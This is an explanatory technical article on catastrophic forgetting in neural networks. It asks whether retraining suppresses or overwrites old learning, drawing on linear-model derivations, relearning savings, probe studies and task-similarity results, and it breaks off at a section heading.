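# Whether neural networks suppress or overwrite old learning when they are retrained

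## What would it mean for retraining to suppress old learning rather than overwrite it?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the function gives the wanted outputs for a set of examples. Retraining means training the same network further on different examples, usually without the old ones. As the network learns the new material, its performance on the old material often drops quickly and sharply. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting or, in the older literature, catastrophic interference.

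Retraining could cause such a drop by removing what the network had learned about the old material, or by leaving much of it in place and only stopping it from reaching the output. An ordinary accuracy test gives the same low score either way.

### How a network learns, and what happens when the data change

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. A network is made of units arranged in layers. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Many units also add a fixed number, called a bias, that works as a threshold. One or more hidden layers sit between the input and the output, and the designer does not specify their activity. The last layer, the readout, turns hidden activity into outputs.

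Training needs a measure of error, the loss. A simple one is the sum of squared differences between the outputs and their targets. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and a gradient step moves every weight a little the other way:

w_new = w_old − η · ∇L(w_old)

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step many times. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch.

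When a network is trained on material A until it performs well, and then on material B alone, the gradient in the second phase comes only from B. No term in the formula preserves performance on A, so the weights that A depends on are free to change. But the second phase starts from the weights learned in the first and changes them in small steps, so the final weights depend on A as well as B, at least in principle. Forgetting is therefore unsurprising, but researchers have to show that A was completely erased rather than assume it.

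### The arithmetic experiment

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen brought the problem to wide attention in 1989 with a network that learned sums. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes and repeats their experiment. The network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units, so 1 and 2 had two units in common. McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the ones problems (1+1, 1+2, 4+1 and so on) until it made no errors, and then on the twos problems. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos, and to 30% after a second. When McCloskey and Cohen mixed the problems from the start, the network could learn the whole addition table, so it had room for both sets.

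Hetherington and Seidenberg's replication showed an even steeper fall. It used two sets of sixteen problems with none in common, and counted an answer as correct when the output was closer to the right pattern than to the pattern for any other answer. Averaged over five runs, the number of correct answers to the ones problems fell from 16 to 8.6 after one epoch of training on the twos, and to 2.8 after five. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in networks meant to model how people recognise things they have studied, and none of the modifications he tried solved it.

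In a classic memory task, people learn a one-word answer to each cue on a list (the A–B list), then a different answer to each of the same cues (the A–C list). O'Reilly and McClelland compare human results on this task with those of McCloskey and Cohen's network. People forget some of the first list as they practice the second, whereas the network's memory of the first list collapses.

These results naturally suggested that retraining erases old learning. A network stores what it learns only in its weights, which all the items share, and each weight can have only one value at a time. O'Reilly and McClelland explain that interference arises when encoding one association disturbs the weights that encode another. If new values have replaced the old ones, the old knowledge no longer seems to be stored anywhere.

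That argument skips a step by inferring the state of the weights directly from the score. A network can give a wrong answer because its hidden activity no longer carries the information, or because the readout no longer uses it properly. Hetherington and Seidenberg pointed out at the time that the weights might still encode something relevant to the ones problems. Researchers have nevertheless continued to equate a poor score with lost learning. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) argues that standard methods for preventing forgetting tacitly treat the loss as irreversible, and that accuracy scores reinforce this assumption.

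### Stored information and accessible information

Psychologists studying human memory had already met this ambiguity. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, played lists of words to 929 high-school students around Toronto. Each word or small group of words followed the name of its category, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". Half the students then wrote down the words they remembered on a sheet of numbered lines. The other half had a sheet with the category names on it and recalled more words on all nine lists, though the difference was clear on only eight. The gap was widest for a list of 48 words from 48 categories, where students given the category names recalled 19.8 more words on average, a gain of 126%.

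Both halves of the students had heard the same words under the same conditions until the test. On average, they must therefore have had the same words in memory and differed only in how they could retrieve them. Guessing does not explain the result. On one list where the gap was small, the students with category names wrote down 3.1 extra words. Chance would have made about 0.16 of those correct, but the actual gain was 1.7.

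Tulving and Pearlstone called information available if it is in storage and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. Koriat (2000) gives the everyday example of an acquaintance's name that someone cannot recall now but recalls later or easily picks out from a list. Recalling a word shows that it was still in storage, but failing to recall it does not establish that it was lost. Even with cues, students in the experiment missed about a quarter of the 48 words, and Tulving and Pearlstone left open that some of the missing words may have decayed or been erased by later ones.

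A similar effect in animals is extinction, in which a learned response declines once the outcome that supported it stops. For example, an animal that has learned to respond to a tone followed by food responds less when the food no longer comes. Extinguished responses often return later, which suggests that at least part of the original learning remained.

### Two definitions that a measurement can decide

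Retraining suppresses old learning if the network stops producing the old behaviour but its weights still hold information specific to that behaviour. If the weights no longer hold that information, retraining has overwritten the old learning, and the network has no advantage over one that never learned the material.

Nobody can read a fact off a list of weights, so we have to define "hold information" by something observable. We can compare two networks that differ only in whether they learned the old material before the retraining, using any measure that bears on that material, such as the pattern of hidden activity or the number of steps needed to learn it. The network that learned the old material has kept something if it does reliably better on at least one such measure. If no measure can tell the two networks apart, the old learning is gone for all practical purposes.

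Suppression is easier to establish than overwriting because a single sound positive result is enough. The case for overwriting rests on tests that find nothing, and a stronger test may always find what a weaker one missed. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives an example in a tiny network whose output units stay at zero until their input passes a threshold. After training that silenced one feature, a usable score for that feature could survive below the threshold, and restoring one earlier bias value partly exposed it. When the hidden layer could also adapt during training, the same repair could fail. The study recommends testing with inputs that lack the feature, measuring an output's size separately from how well it distinguishes cases, and stating which parts of the internal representation the training could change. Because the network is so small and the feature is a known input, the study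 offers a possible mechanism but little evidence about how often large models work this way.

### Why the comparison must be a network that never learned

Comparing a retrained network's score on the old task with its score before retraining shows how far performance has fallen, but not whether the old learning survives. A network whose score falls to zero may have only suppressed what it learned, and one that scores well above zero may have kept none of it.

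In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched abruptly to another. To track how a model lost German while learning French, they attached the text-writing part of a German model to the French learner's changing sound-processing part and measured how often the pair correctly predicted the next piece of German text. The score fell to 25.9%, barely above the 25.4% that the text-writing part reached on randomly shuffled input by guessing likely continuations from the preceding text alone. By this measure, almost none of the German was left. Yet the same kind of model later relearned German faster than models that had never been trained on it, so some of the earlier learning had survived.

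The right comparison for a retrained network is a matched network that never learned the old material. The matching takes care, because almost any earlier training leaves something useful behind. Plantinga and colleagues therefore added models that had learned English before French. They compared each model's internal organisation of German speech with that of a German-only model. Over a baseline of models with no shared language, the excess similarity was 8.3% for models that began with German and 6.3% for those that began with English, with overlapping margins of error. Much of the apparent trace of German may thus be a trace of Germanic sounds in general, and the relearning test was needed to isolate a part specific to German.

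In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) matched histories even more closely, using 576 invented facts and a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. In one history, the model learned a fact. In the control history, it saw the same names, answer words and sentence forms, but never the pairing that made up the fact. In a third, it learned a wrong answer to the same question. Each fact was used in all three histories across different runs, so that no history had more of the easy facts. Every model then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts. Without this design, an advantage in relearning might show only that the model had seen the name before or had practised that type of question.

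Even so, Zhou never got the output scores of the taught and untaught models to match exactly. At the point of deepest forgetting, the taught model still assigned the right answer odds about one and a half times as high as the untaught model did. A harsher procedure nearly eliminated this difference, but the match was uninformative because the procedure reduced both models to chance and badly damaged their general language ability. Zhou also found that two models with identical histories but different random seeds differed by more than the margin set in advance for calling two histories equivalent. A difference between a retrained network and its control is therefore weak evidence of retained learning unless it exceeds the normal variation between runs.

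Hetherington and Seidenberg had used a simpler control in 1989. After training their network on the ones and then the twos, they retrained it on the ones together with the threes, which it had never learned, and compared its progress on the two sets. Both sets were equally hard for a fresh network, so any difference in progress could not be explained by one set being easier. Practice on the twos might still have prepared the network better for the ones than for the threes. A control network first trained only on the twos would have settled that.

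### Part hidden, part gone

Old learning need not survive whole or vanish whole. With a suitable measure m, one can express what remains as a fraction:

retained fraction = (m_retrained − m_control) / (m_before − m_control)

where m_before is the value just before retraining. A fraction of 1 means that everything the measure picks up is still there, and 0 means that the network has fallen back to the level of its control.

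*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a language model on facts one after another, then examined those about which the model could no longer answer any question. For facts taught by repeated statements, a sentence stating the fact kept about 69% of the log-probability it had gained from the original training. The model's wrong answers mostly gave the newest fact it had learned. However, the gain is measured from the model before it learned any facts, rather than from a model trained on all the later facts but not this one, so some of the 69% could come from general practice with sentences of that form.

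The fraction also depends on how it is measured and where in the network. In Plantinga and colleagues' models, the similarity to German-only models was in the lowest layers, which handle raw sound, and was close to zero in higher layers. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, find that both processes affect the same facts: a reversible loss of access that affects many old facts together, and a slower, lasting erosion of each one. They conclude that measuring accuracy at a single moment is not enough to distinguish hidden knowledge from erased knowledge.

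### Three kinds of retraining

Studies of forgetting use the same word for procedures that place quite different demands on the network, so results from one procedure may not apply to another.

In much of the literature, retraining uses new inputs with new answers, such as the twos problems or the biographies of invented people on which Palit and colleagues retrained their models. The new data doesn't contradict the old answers, and the network could in principle answer both sets correctly, as McCloskey and Cohen's did with mixed training. Any forgetting is therefore a by-product of shared weights.

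When the inputs stay the same but the correct answers change, the old answer becomes an error, and the loss cannot fall unless the network stops giving it. A drop in the old behaviour therefore shows that training succeeded, but not whether the network undid the earlier change or added something that counteracts it. Extinction in animals is a case of this kind, since the tone stays the same and only its consequence changes. The A–B, A–C task comes close, though McCloskey and Cohen gave their network an extra input that marked which list it was on, so a perfect learner could have kept both sets of answers. In other cases, the inputs overlap without being identical. Hetherington and Seidenberg trained a word-reading network on PINT, which damaged its pronunciation of TINT, a word that shares most of its letters with PINT but has a different vowel sound.

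Retraining can also use a narrower selection of the old data. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a model on an artificial grammar in which every symbol could expand in several interchangeable ways, then continued training on sequences that used only some of these expansions, in one case three out of six. The continued training included no new rules and no explicit penalty for using a deleted expansion, but the model soon stopped producing the deleted ones. To do this, it only had to shift probability among outputs it could already produce. It didn't need to lose the ability to interpret a deleted expansion in its input, which Luo and colleagues tested separately. They did the same with a model that had learned two natural languages and then continued on one. Much of the fine-tuning of large language models is similar,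 since it typically uses a narrower range of text than the original training did.

### The main tests

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's frozen hidden activity. It tests whether the hidden layers still carry information that the outputs no longer show. Relearning tests check for savings, which occur when the retrained network regains the old material in fewer steps than it needs for comparable material it never learned. Recovery tests check whether the old behaviour returns while training continues without any of the old material. Weight-space tests measure the loss along the straight line between the old weights and the new. If the loss stays low all the way, the two networks have linear mode connectivity.

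## When does gradient descent undo an earlier change exactly, and when does something remain?

Retraining changes a network only through the gradient of the new loss. In very simple networks, this fact is enough to determine what happens to the earlier learning. The simplest such network is a linear model with no hidden layer.

### What new training cannot reach in a linear model

A linear model multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results, so its output is w · x. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for an input x with target y is

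∇L = (w · x − y) x

The part in brackets is the error, a single number, so every step moves the weights along the line of the input. With several new inputs, each step is a sum of multiples of them, and the set of all such sums is their span. Any part of the old weights at right angles to that span stays the same, however long training lasts.

Suppose a model with two weights starts at (0, 0) and learns to output 1 for the input x1 = (1, 0). Its weights become (1, 0). It then learns to output 0 for x2 = (0.6, 0.8), which points partly in the same direction. Before this second phase its output for x2 is 0.6, so the error is 0.6, and training removes the error by subtracting 0.6 times x2:

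(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The output for x2 is now 0, and the output for x1 has fallen from 1 to 0.64. A never-trained control that started at (0, 0) and saw only x2 would already give the right output for x2, so its weights would not change and its output for x1 would be 0. The retained fraction is therefore 0.64.

The fall of 0.36 is the overlap between the two inputs (x1 · x2 = 0.6) multiplied by the initial error on the new input (also 0.6). If x2 were at right angles to x1, the overlap would be zero, and so would the fall. If x2 were identical to x1, the overlap and the error would both be 1, and the weights would return to (0, 0).

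The new target affects the score on the old material, but not how much of the old learning remains. If the target for x2 were −1 instead of 0, the error would be 1.6 and the output for x1 would drop to 0.04. That looks like almost complete forgetting, but the control would output −0.6 for x1, so the gap between the two models would still be 0.64. In a linear model trained until it fits the new data, that gap depends only on the inputs.

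Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) analyse long sequences of such tasks in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* They show that training moves the weights to the nearest point at which all the new answers are correct. If some set of weights would answer every task correctly, no phase of training moves the model further from those weights, even when the old answers get worse. In the example, the weights (1, −0.75) would answer both inputs correctly. The model's distance from them falls from 1.25 to 0.75 after the first phase and to 0.45 after the second, although the second phase makes the answer to x1 worse.

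For two such tasks, Evron and colleagues prove that a model forgets nothing, whatever the answers, if and only if every angle between the two sets of inputs is 0 or 90 degrees. After one pass through both tasks, the model can forget most at 45 degrees, where the product of the overlap and the possible error peaks. The overlap falls as the angle grows, while the possible error rises. The error is limited at small angles because a single rule with weights of limited size must give nearly identical inputs nearly identical answers.

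The weight changes for two tasks can overlap less in a larger model. *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (2022) considers a second task made by randomly rotating the first task's inputs. A linear model with enough weights, trained on one task and then the other, does well on both because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles.

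In a network with hidden layers, the relevant overlap is between the gradients of the outputs. It measures how far a step that changes the output for a new input also changes the output for an old one. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, use it to predict forgetting before any new training takes place:

change in old outputs = −K_AB K_BB⁻¹ r_B

Here r_B lists the errors on the new inputs, K_AB holds the overlaps between old and new inputs, and K_BB⁻¹ corrects for overlaps among the new inputs. In the two-weight example, the formula gives −0.6 × 1 × 0.6 = −0.36. It is exact for squared error when only a linear readout changes. When the hidden layers also learn, it is an approximation, because the gradients change as the weights move. On image tasks, the predicted and actual changes pointed in almost the same direction. One to six directions among the possible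 output changes accounted for 50–90% of the forgetting, so a few coordinated shifts in the outputs can cause a large drop in performance.

Whether the weights stay unchanged in directions outside the span depends on the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into steps. Large steps and random batches of examples don't change them in those directions, because each update is still a sum of multiples of the new inputs. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also shrinks the part of the weights outside the span. Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales the step for each weight separately, so its steps leave the span. If started afresh on x2, Adam would move both weights by the same amount and end near (0.57, −0.43) instead of (0.64, −0.48).

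### When training retraces its path

When a linear model is retrained on the same input with its original output as the target, it loses everything it learned. A short derivation shows that a network with hidden layers can do the same under strict conditions.

Let f(w) be the network's single output for one fixed input. The output can depend on the weights in any smooth way. For half the squared error, the gradient is

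∇L = (f(w) − y) ∇f(w)

The target y appears only in the error. The error determines how fast the weights move and whether they go forwards or backwards, but they always move along the line of ∇f(w). If the steps are infinitesimally small, the weights therefore stay on a fixed curve, whatever the target. The output keeps rising in one direction along this curve, so each output value occurs at only one point on it.

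Suppose the output starts at 0, and training raises it to 1 and then lowers it back to 0. The weights retrace their path and, in the limit of long training, end exactly where they began. The hidden layers also return to their original state, so no probe or relearning test could find a trace of the change.

The smallest network with a hidden unit has two weights in series, u and v, and outputs f = uvx. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) shows that training this network in infinitesimal steps keeps u² − v² constant, whatever the data. With x = 1, suppose the weights (u, v) start at (3, 0), so the output is 0 and u² − v² is 9. Training the output up to 20 moves the weights to (5, 4), since 5 × 4 = 20 and 25 − 16 = 9. Training it back down to 0 returns them to (3, 0), even though other pairs, such as (7, 0) and (0, 2), also give an output of 0.

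The derivation requires that:

- there is one input with one output, or all the outputs have gradients along the same line, as they do in the two-weight network;
- the loss depends on the weights only through that output;
- the steps are infinitesimal, with no momentum, weight decay or noise;
- the gradient of the output never vanishes along the way;
- retraining ends at exactly the original output.

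The final condition matters because, if the output was 0.2 before any training, training it back down to 0 takes the weights past their starting point. When all the conditions hold, extinction completely undoes the earlier learning, as it does for a single cue in the Rescorla-Wagner model of animal conditioning.

### Relaxing the conditions

With several inputs or outputs, each step combines several gradients in proportion to their errors, and these proportions change during training. A linear model still returns to its starting weights once all its outputs on the trained inputs are back at their original values. In a network with hidden layers, the gradients also change direction as the weights move. Alternating between two directions can then produce a net shift in a third, much as a driver can move a car sideways into a parking space by rolling and steering. The Lie bracket measures this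 shift. If the brackets add no directions beyond those the gradients already span, restoring the outputs also restores the weights, at least for changes that are not too large. Otherwise, the weights can remain changed even after the outputs are restored.

Some sequence of training could restore every output of a network and still leave its weights changed, even in a two-layer network whose units simply add up their inputs. With r hidden units, there are r² independent ways to change the weights without changing any output, provided r is small enough compared with the numbers of inputs and outputs. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2024), in *Keep the Momentum*, count r(r+1)/2 quantities that training in infinitesimal steps conserves in such a network. With one hidden unit, both counts are 1, and the conserved quantity determines the weights for given outputs. With two units, the counts are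 4 and 3, so the conserved quantities are too few to determine the weights.

The Lie bracket also shows why the order of training matters. One step on task A followed by one on task B ends at slightly different weights from the same steps in reverse, and the difference is approximately

η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

where g is a task's gradient and H, its Hessian, describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, derived the bracket's role in successive training steps and conjectured a link to catastrophic forgetting. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, tested the link by training small networks on pairs of two-class image tasks. The size of the bracket was estimated during the first 20 steps on the new task, using a stored summary of the old task and none of its data. When the network had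 learned the old task well and each task had its own outputs, the estimate ranked the runs by later forgetting with correlations of 0.70 to 0.81. In a network that had only reached 78% accuracy, the correlation was −0.12. The weights thus depend on the order of training in a way that can help predict forgetting, but a trace of the order is not evidence that knowledge of the old task survives.

With finite steps, gradient descent does not exactly retrace its path, even in a network with one input and one output. In the two-weight network, a single step can move the weights (u, v) from (3, 0) to (3, 1), which lowers u² − v² from 9 to 8. If infinitesimal steps then bring the output back to 0, the weights end at about (2.83, 0). Each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − (η × error)². Because the error is squared, its sign has no effect, so the deviations on the way up and on the way down add together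 instead of cancelling.

The change left in those weights would make the network relearn slightly more slowly than one that had never been trained. The network's output responds to an error at a rate proportional to u² + v², which has fallen from 9 to 8 at the point where the output is 0. The leftover change is therefore not useful memory, and imperfect retracing alone does not show that the old learning was suppressed.

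Momentum makes each step continue part of the previous one, so the current weights alone no longer determine the direction of the next step. Marcotte and colleagues find that momentum reduces the number of conserved quantities in the two-layer linear network to r(r−1)/2, where r is the number of hidden units, when r is small enough. With a single hidden unit, none remain. In networks of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, momentum removes all of them. Weight decay also prevents the weights from retracing their path, because it pulls them towards zero both when the change is made and when it is being undone.

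Random batches add noise to the gradient. According to *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025), this noise makes otherwise conserved quantities drift systematically, in a direction that depends on how the noise varies across weight space. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) accounts for noise, momentum, weight decay and finite steps together, and gives equations for 12,751 combinations of weights in a large image-recognition network. Researchers can therefore calculate how these combinations change even when they are no longer conserved.

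### Why the push against an old answer fades

Networks that choose among many possible answers, including language models, usually train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. The network gives each answer i a score z_i and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability. Its gradient with respect to a wrong answer's score equals the probability the network gives that answer. Training therefore pushes down the score of an unwanted answer 900 times more weakly when its probability is 0.1% than when it is 90%.

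Unlike squared error, cross-entropy has no finite scores at which the old output is fully corrected, so training keeps lowering the old answer's score, but ever more slowly. If there are two possible answers and training can adjust their scores freely, cutting the old one's probability from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as long as cutting it from 10% to 1%. The old answer has nearly disappeared from the network's behaviour while its score is still falling. Training can reduce the loss by lowering the old answer's score relative to the new one's, without having to remove the hidden features that supported the old answer.

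Palit and colleagues show this in a minimal model of factual memory. They divided the possible answers into two halves and retrained the model on new facts whose answers all came from one half. The readout weights for the unused half received a gradient only while the model still gave those answers appreciable probability for the new facts, which stopped early in retraining. The hidden activity for all the old facts shifted together in a direction that favoured the new answers. Even when recall was at its lowest, the model still ranked the correct answer first within the unused half for most old facts with answers there. Removing the part of the weight change that caused the shared shift restored recall of those facts almost completely, even with the retrained readout left in place, which shows that they had been suppressed rather than overwritten.

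When the push fades, only one cause of damage goes away. Individual old facts were lastingly eroded partly because their hidden activity drifted towards the answers of the new facts they most resembled. Old facts whose answers lay in the same half as the new ones were damaged most, because retraining kept adjusting the readout weights they depended on.

In the artificial-grammar experiments of Luo and colleagues, the first gradient depends on how much the new data change the probability of each next symbol, and it equals the new probability minus the old one if the hidden features stay fixed. Expansions higher in the grammar's hierarchy have a weaker statistical connection to individual symbols, so the gradient against deleted expansions is smaller and suppressing them takes longer. The time grew roughly as m^(ℓ/2), where m is the number of expansions kept for each symbol and ℓ is the level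 in the hierarchy. With three kept, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below. Luo and colleagues can justify this explanation only for the lowest level, and it is not yet known why it also fits the higher ones.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the weak push that remains eventually destroys the hidden learning. They changed the loss to ignore any wrong symbol whose score had fallen far enough below the highest one. The model's use of deleted expansions then levelled off at a low rate instead of continuing to fall. But its internal representations of those expansions deteriorated on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression was not the cause. They attribute the deterioration to slow drift from noise in the updates.

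### Which pairs of tasks do the most damage

Similar tasks could interfere more because they use the same weights, or less because the same weights suit both. In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) studied this by training a "student" network on correct answers supplied by two "teacher" networks, one for each task. The angle between the teachers' input weights sets how similar the required features are. The student uses one hidden layer for both tasks but has a separate readout for each.

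Lee and colleagues derived equations for the student network's error that become exact as the number of inputs grows. The student forgot most when the two tasks were moderately similar, even though it had enough hidden units to learn both perfectly. The researchers suggest that the student can more easily assign different hidden units to unrelated teachers than to partly similar ones. When the teachers had identical features, the student forgot quickly at first but then recovered much of its performance.

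Simulations with many hidden units varied the similarity of the teachers' readouts as well as their features. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when features and readouts were about equally similar. The student's old readout stayed unchanged while it learned the second task, so the forgetting came from changes in the hidden layer. Those changes could rearrange the old information without destroying it.

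Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, analysed a linear network in which both tasks share a single readout. The inputs and answers of each task come from a small set of underlying variables. The correlation a describes how similarly these variables produce the inputs in the two tasks, and b does the same for the answers. On average,

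retention = 1 − a²(a² − 2ab + 1)

A retention of 1 means the first task is intact, and 0 means the network does no better on it than before any training.

| Similarity of inputs (a) | Similarity of answers (b) | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |

New inputs with familiar answers do little harm. With b = 1, the loss is greatest at a = 0.5, which agrees with other findings that intermediate similarity is worst, but it is only about 6%. Familiar inputs with unrelated new answers are far more damaging. Because the old inputs look like the new ones, the network responds to them strongly, but with outputs unrelated to the correct answers. An output of zero would already miss the correct answer, and a strong unrelated output adds a second error of about the same size, so performance falls below that of an untrained network.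 Hiratani found the same pattern in handwritten-digit tasks, where rearranging the input pixels left retention high but changing the required answers pushed it below chance.

These retention scores don't compare the network with a control that was never trained on the first task. In this linear network, when the inputs are identical (a = 1), training on the second task resets all the weights that the first task had trained, whatever the second task's answers are. A network that had learned only the second task would therefore do just as well on the first. When the answers are also identical, retention is perfect only because the second task has taught them again. The old learning is overwritten equally in all three rows with a = 1, but the score shows the loss only when the answers differ.

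Some recent results on task similarity seem to conflict. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) derives upper bounds on forgetting that never fall as tasks become less similar, and in its experiments forgetting rose with the number of classes in the later task that were absent from the first. Counting shared classes combines similarity of inputs with similarity of answers, so this result need not contradict the finding that unrelated inputs are safe. Bounds can also mislead when they are far from the actual amount of forgetting. Evron and colleagues argue that such a bound led to an earlier conclusion that greater similarity increases the risk of forgetting.

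*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a review of this research, cites a 2025 claim that tasks pulling in opposite directions are the most harmful. That fits the linear example, in which changing the new target from 0 to −1 almost eliminated the old output. The review also notes that theories of task similarity predict which combinations of tasks cause forgetting but don't explain what happens to the network's internal representations.

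## Do the hidden layers still hold what the outputs no longer show?

To train a linear probe, researchers run examples of the old task through the frozen network and record the activity h(x) of one hidden layer for each example x. They then train a new classifier on these recordings, using the correct old answers:

scores = W h(x) + b

Only W and b change during this training. If the probe then does well on old-task examples it was not trained on, the hidden layer still separates the old classes well enough for a simple readout to tell them apart.

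A probe can succeed where the network's readout fails, because the readout works only if the hidden activity has a particular form. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, give the example of a change that only shuffles the units feeding into the readout. Each readout weight would then multiply the activity of the wrong unit, and accuracy on the old task would collapse even though no information was lost. A new probe would learn the new order and score as well as before.

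Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, define two measures of forgetting on this basis:

shallow forgetting = A_before − A_after

deep forgetting = P_before − P_after

A is the network's own accuracy on the old task, and P is the accuracy of a probe trained afresh each time. Shallow forgetting here means the whole drop in A, so it includes the effect of any damage to the hidden layers. A new readout could repair roughly the difference between the two measures.

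### Where in the network the damage lies

In an early study, *What is Happening Inside a Continual Learning Model?*, Murata, Toyota and Ohara (2020) trained image classifiers on five two-class tasks in a row. They then froze the early layers, reset all the later ones to random values, and trained those later layers, rather than just a linear readout, on all five tasks together. If the resulting network matched one trained on all five tasks together from the start, the frozen layers still supplied what the old tasks needed.

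With handwritten digits, the match held at every hidden layer, so only the output showed forgetting. With photographs of house numbers, a shortfall appeared from the fourth of six points along the network, and with the more varied photographs of CIFAR-10 it appeared from the second. In both cases it grew towards the output. The digit result is weaker evidence than it looks, because digits are easy to classify and layers trained on just two of them might work for all ten. The study did not check this against a network whose early layers had never learned the old digits.

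Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for the layers responsible for forgetting. They divided CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes and trained three types of image network on one task and then the other, with a separate readout for each task. They then measured how similar each layer's activity was before and after training on the second task. Layers near the input hardly changed, while those near the output changed a great deal. Freezing the lowest few layers during the second task had little effect on how well the network learned it.

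Ramasesh and colleagues also reset some layers of the retrained network to their weights from the end of the first task. Resetting the highest layers raised accuracy on the first task far more than resetting the same number of the lowest layers. This shows that the damage was mainly in the upper layers, and that the retrained lower layers still worked with the old upper ones. But the old weights came from a saved copy, so the result is not evidence that the retrained upper layers had kept anything from the first task.

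Davari and colleagues repeated the two-task experiment with probes. The accuracy of the ResNet, a widely used type of image network, fell from about 85% to 64% on the first task. The table gives the probe accuracy for each block of layers, next to the similarity scores Ramasesh and colleagues measured.

| Block, from input to output | Similarity before and after | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after |
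|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 63.5% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 0.93 | 68.2% | 69.5% |
| 3 | 0.88 | 71.6% | 71.3% |
| 4 | 0.78 | 77.6% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 0.31 | 80.1% | 79.0% |
| 6 | 0.22 | 85.8% | 80.1% |

Activity in the fifth block bore little resemblance to what it had been before retraining, as measured by the similarity score, but a probe lost only about one point. Hidden activity can therefore change a lot without losing much information. Even in the last block, deep forgetting was under 6 points, compared with a drop of more than 20 at the output.

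The gap between output and probe accuracy was wider over a longer sequence of tasks. Davari and colleagues trained a ResNet on ten tasks of ten classes each, taken from CIFAR-100. Its accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8% (chance is 10%), but a probe at the end of the sequence still reached 64.8%. Making the network four times as wide hardly changed the final output accuracy (21.2%) but raised the probe's to 70.5%. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) derives mathematically that hidden layers forget faster and more completely the deeper they are, and more slowly in wider networks. Its experiments support both results.

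### What a few stored examples protect

Many methods for preventing forgetting use replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training. Lanzillotta and colleagues measured how the number of stored examples affects each kind of forgetting. They divided each of three image collections into ten tasks: CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) and CUB-200 (200 bird species). They trained an 11-million-weight ResNet on CIFAR-100 and another ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, both starting from random weights. They also trained an 86-million-weight vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and a 24-million-weight ResNet on CUB-200, both already trained on the large ImageNet collection. The probes read the last hidden layer.

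A small store of old examples prevented most deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting required a far larger one. The gap between the two closed only when the networks replayed nearly all the old data. The same gap appeared with three other replay methods on CIFAR-100.

Lanzillotta and colleagues attribute the gap to the way a network fits a small store of old images. Late in training, the hidden activity for the stored images of each class clusters tightly around a single point. Many different readouts can separate these clusters perfectly, and training does not favor one that also works for the other old images, whose activity is more spread out. The readout can therefore classify every stored image correctly and still misclassify most of the rest, although a better readout exists.

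The arrangement of the outputs matters too. The experiments covered networks with a separate readout for each task, networks with one readout that gained new classes, and networks that kept the same labels but applied them to new kinds of image in each task. A variant of the CIFAR-100 experiment measured all three, using four tasks of 25 classes, a last hidden layer narrowed to ten units and a store of 5% of the old images.

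| Arrangement | Shallow forgetting (points) | Deep forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One readout that gains new classes | 52.3 | 26.2 |
| One readout with fixed labels and new kinds of image | 46.4 | 35.1 |
| Separate readout for each task | 18.5 | 14.9 |

In this variant, deep forgetting was worst when the labels stayed fixed, although researchers often regard adding new classes as the hardest arrangement. In the main experiments, it reached similar levels in both arrangements. When the labels stay the same and the inputs change, most of the loss at the output is thus also a loss in the hidden layer, at least as measured by a linear probe. With a single readout, one probe had to cover all the classes, which is a harder test than choosing among the classes of one task, so these figures are not directly comparable with those of Davari and colleagues.

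Pretrained networks had almost no deep forgetting, even with very little replay. This is useful for anyone who wants to reuse them, but it is weak evidence that they retained what they learned from earlier tasks. A network trained on ImageNet can already tell many objects apart before it sees the first task, so its hidden layers could support that task just as well even if it had retained nothing from training on it.

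### How slowly the old signal fades

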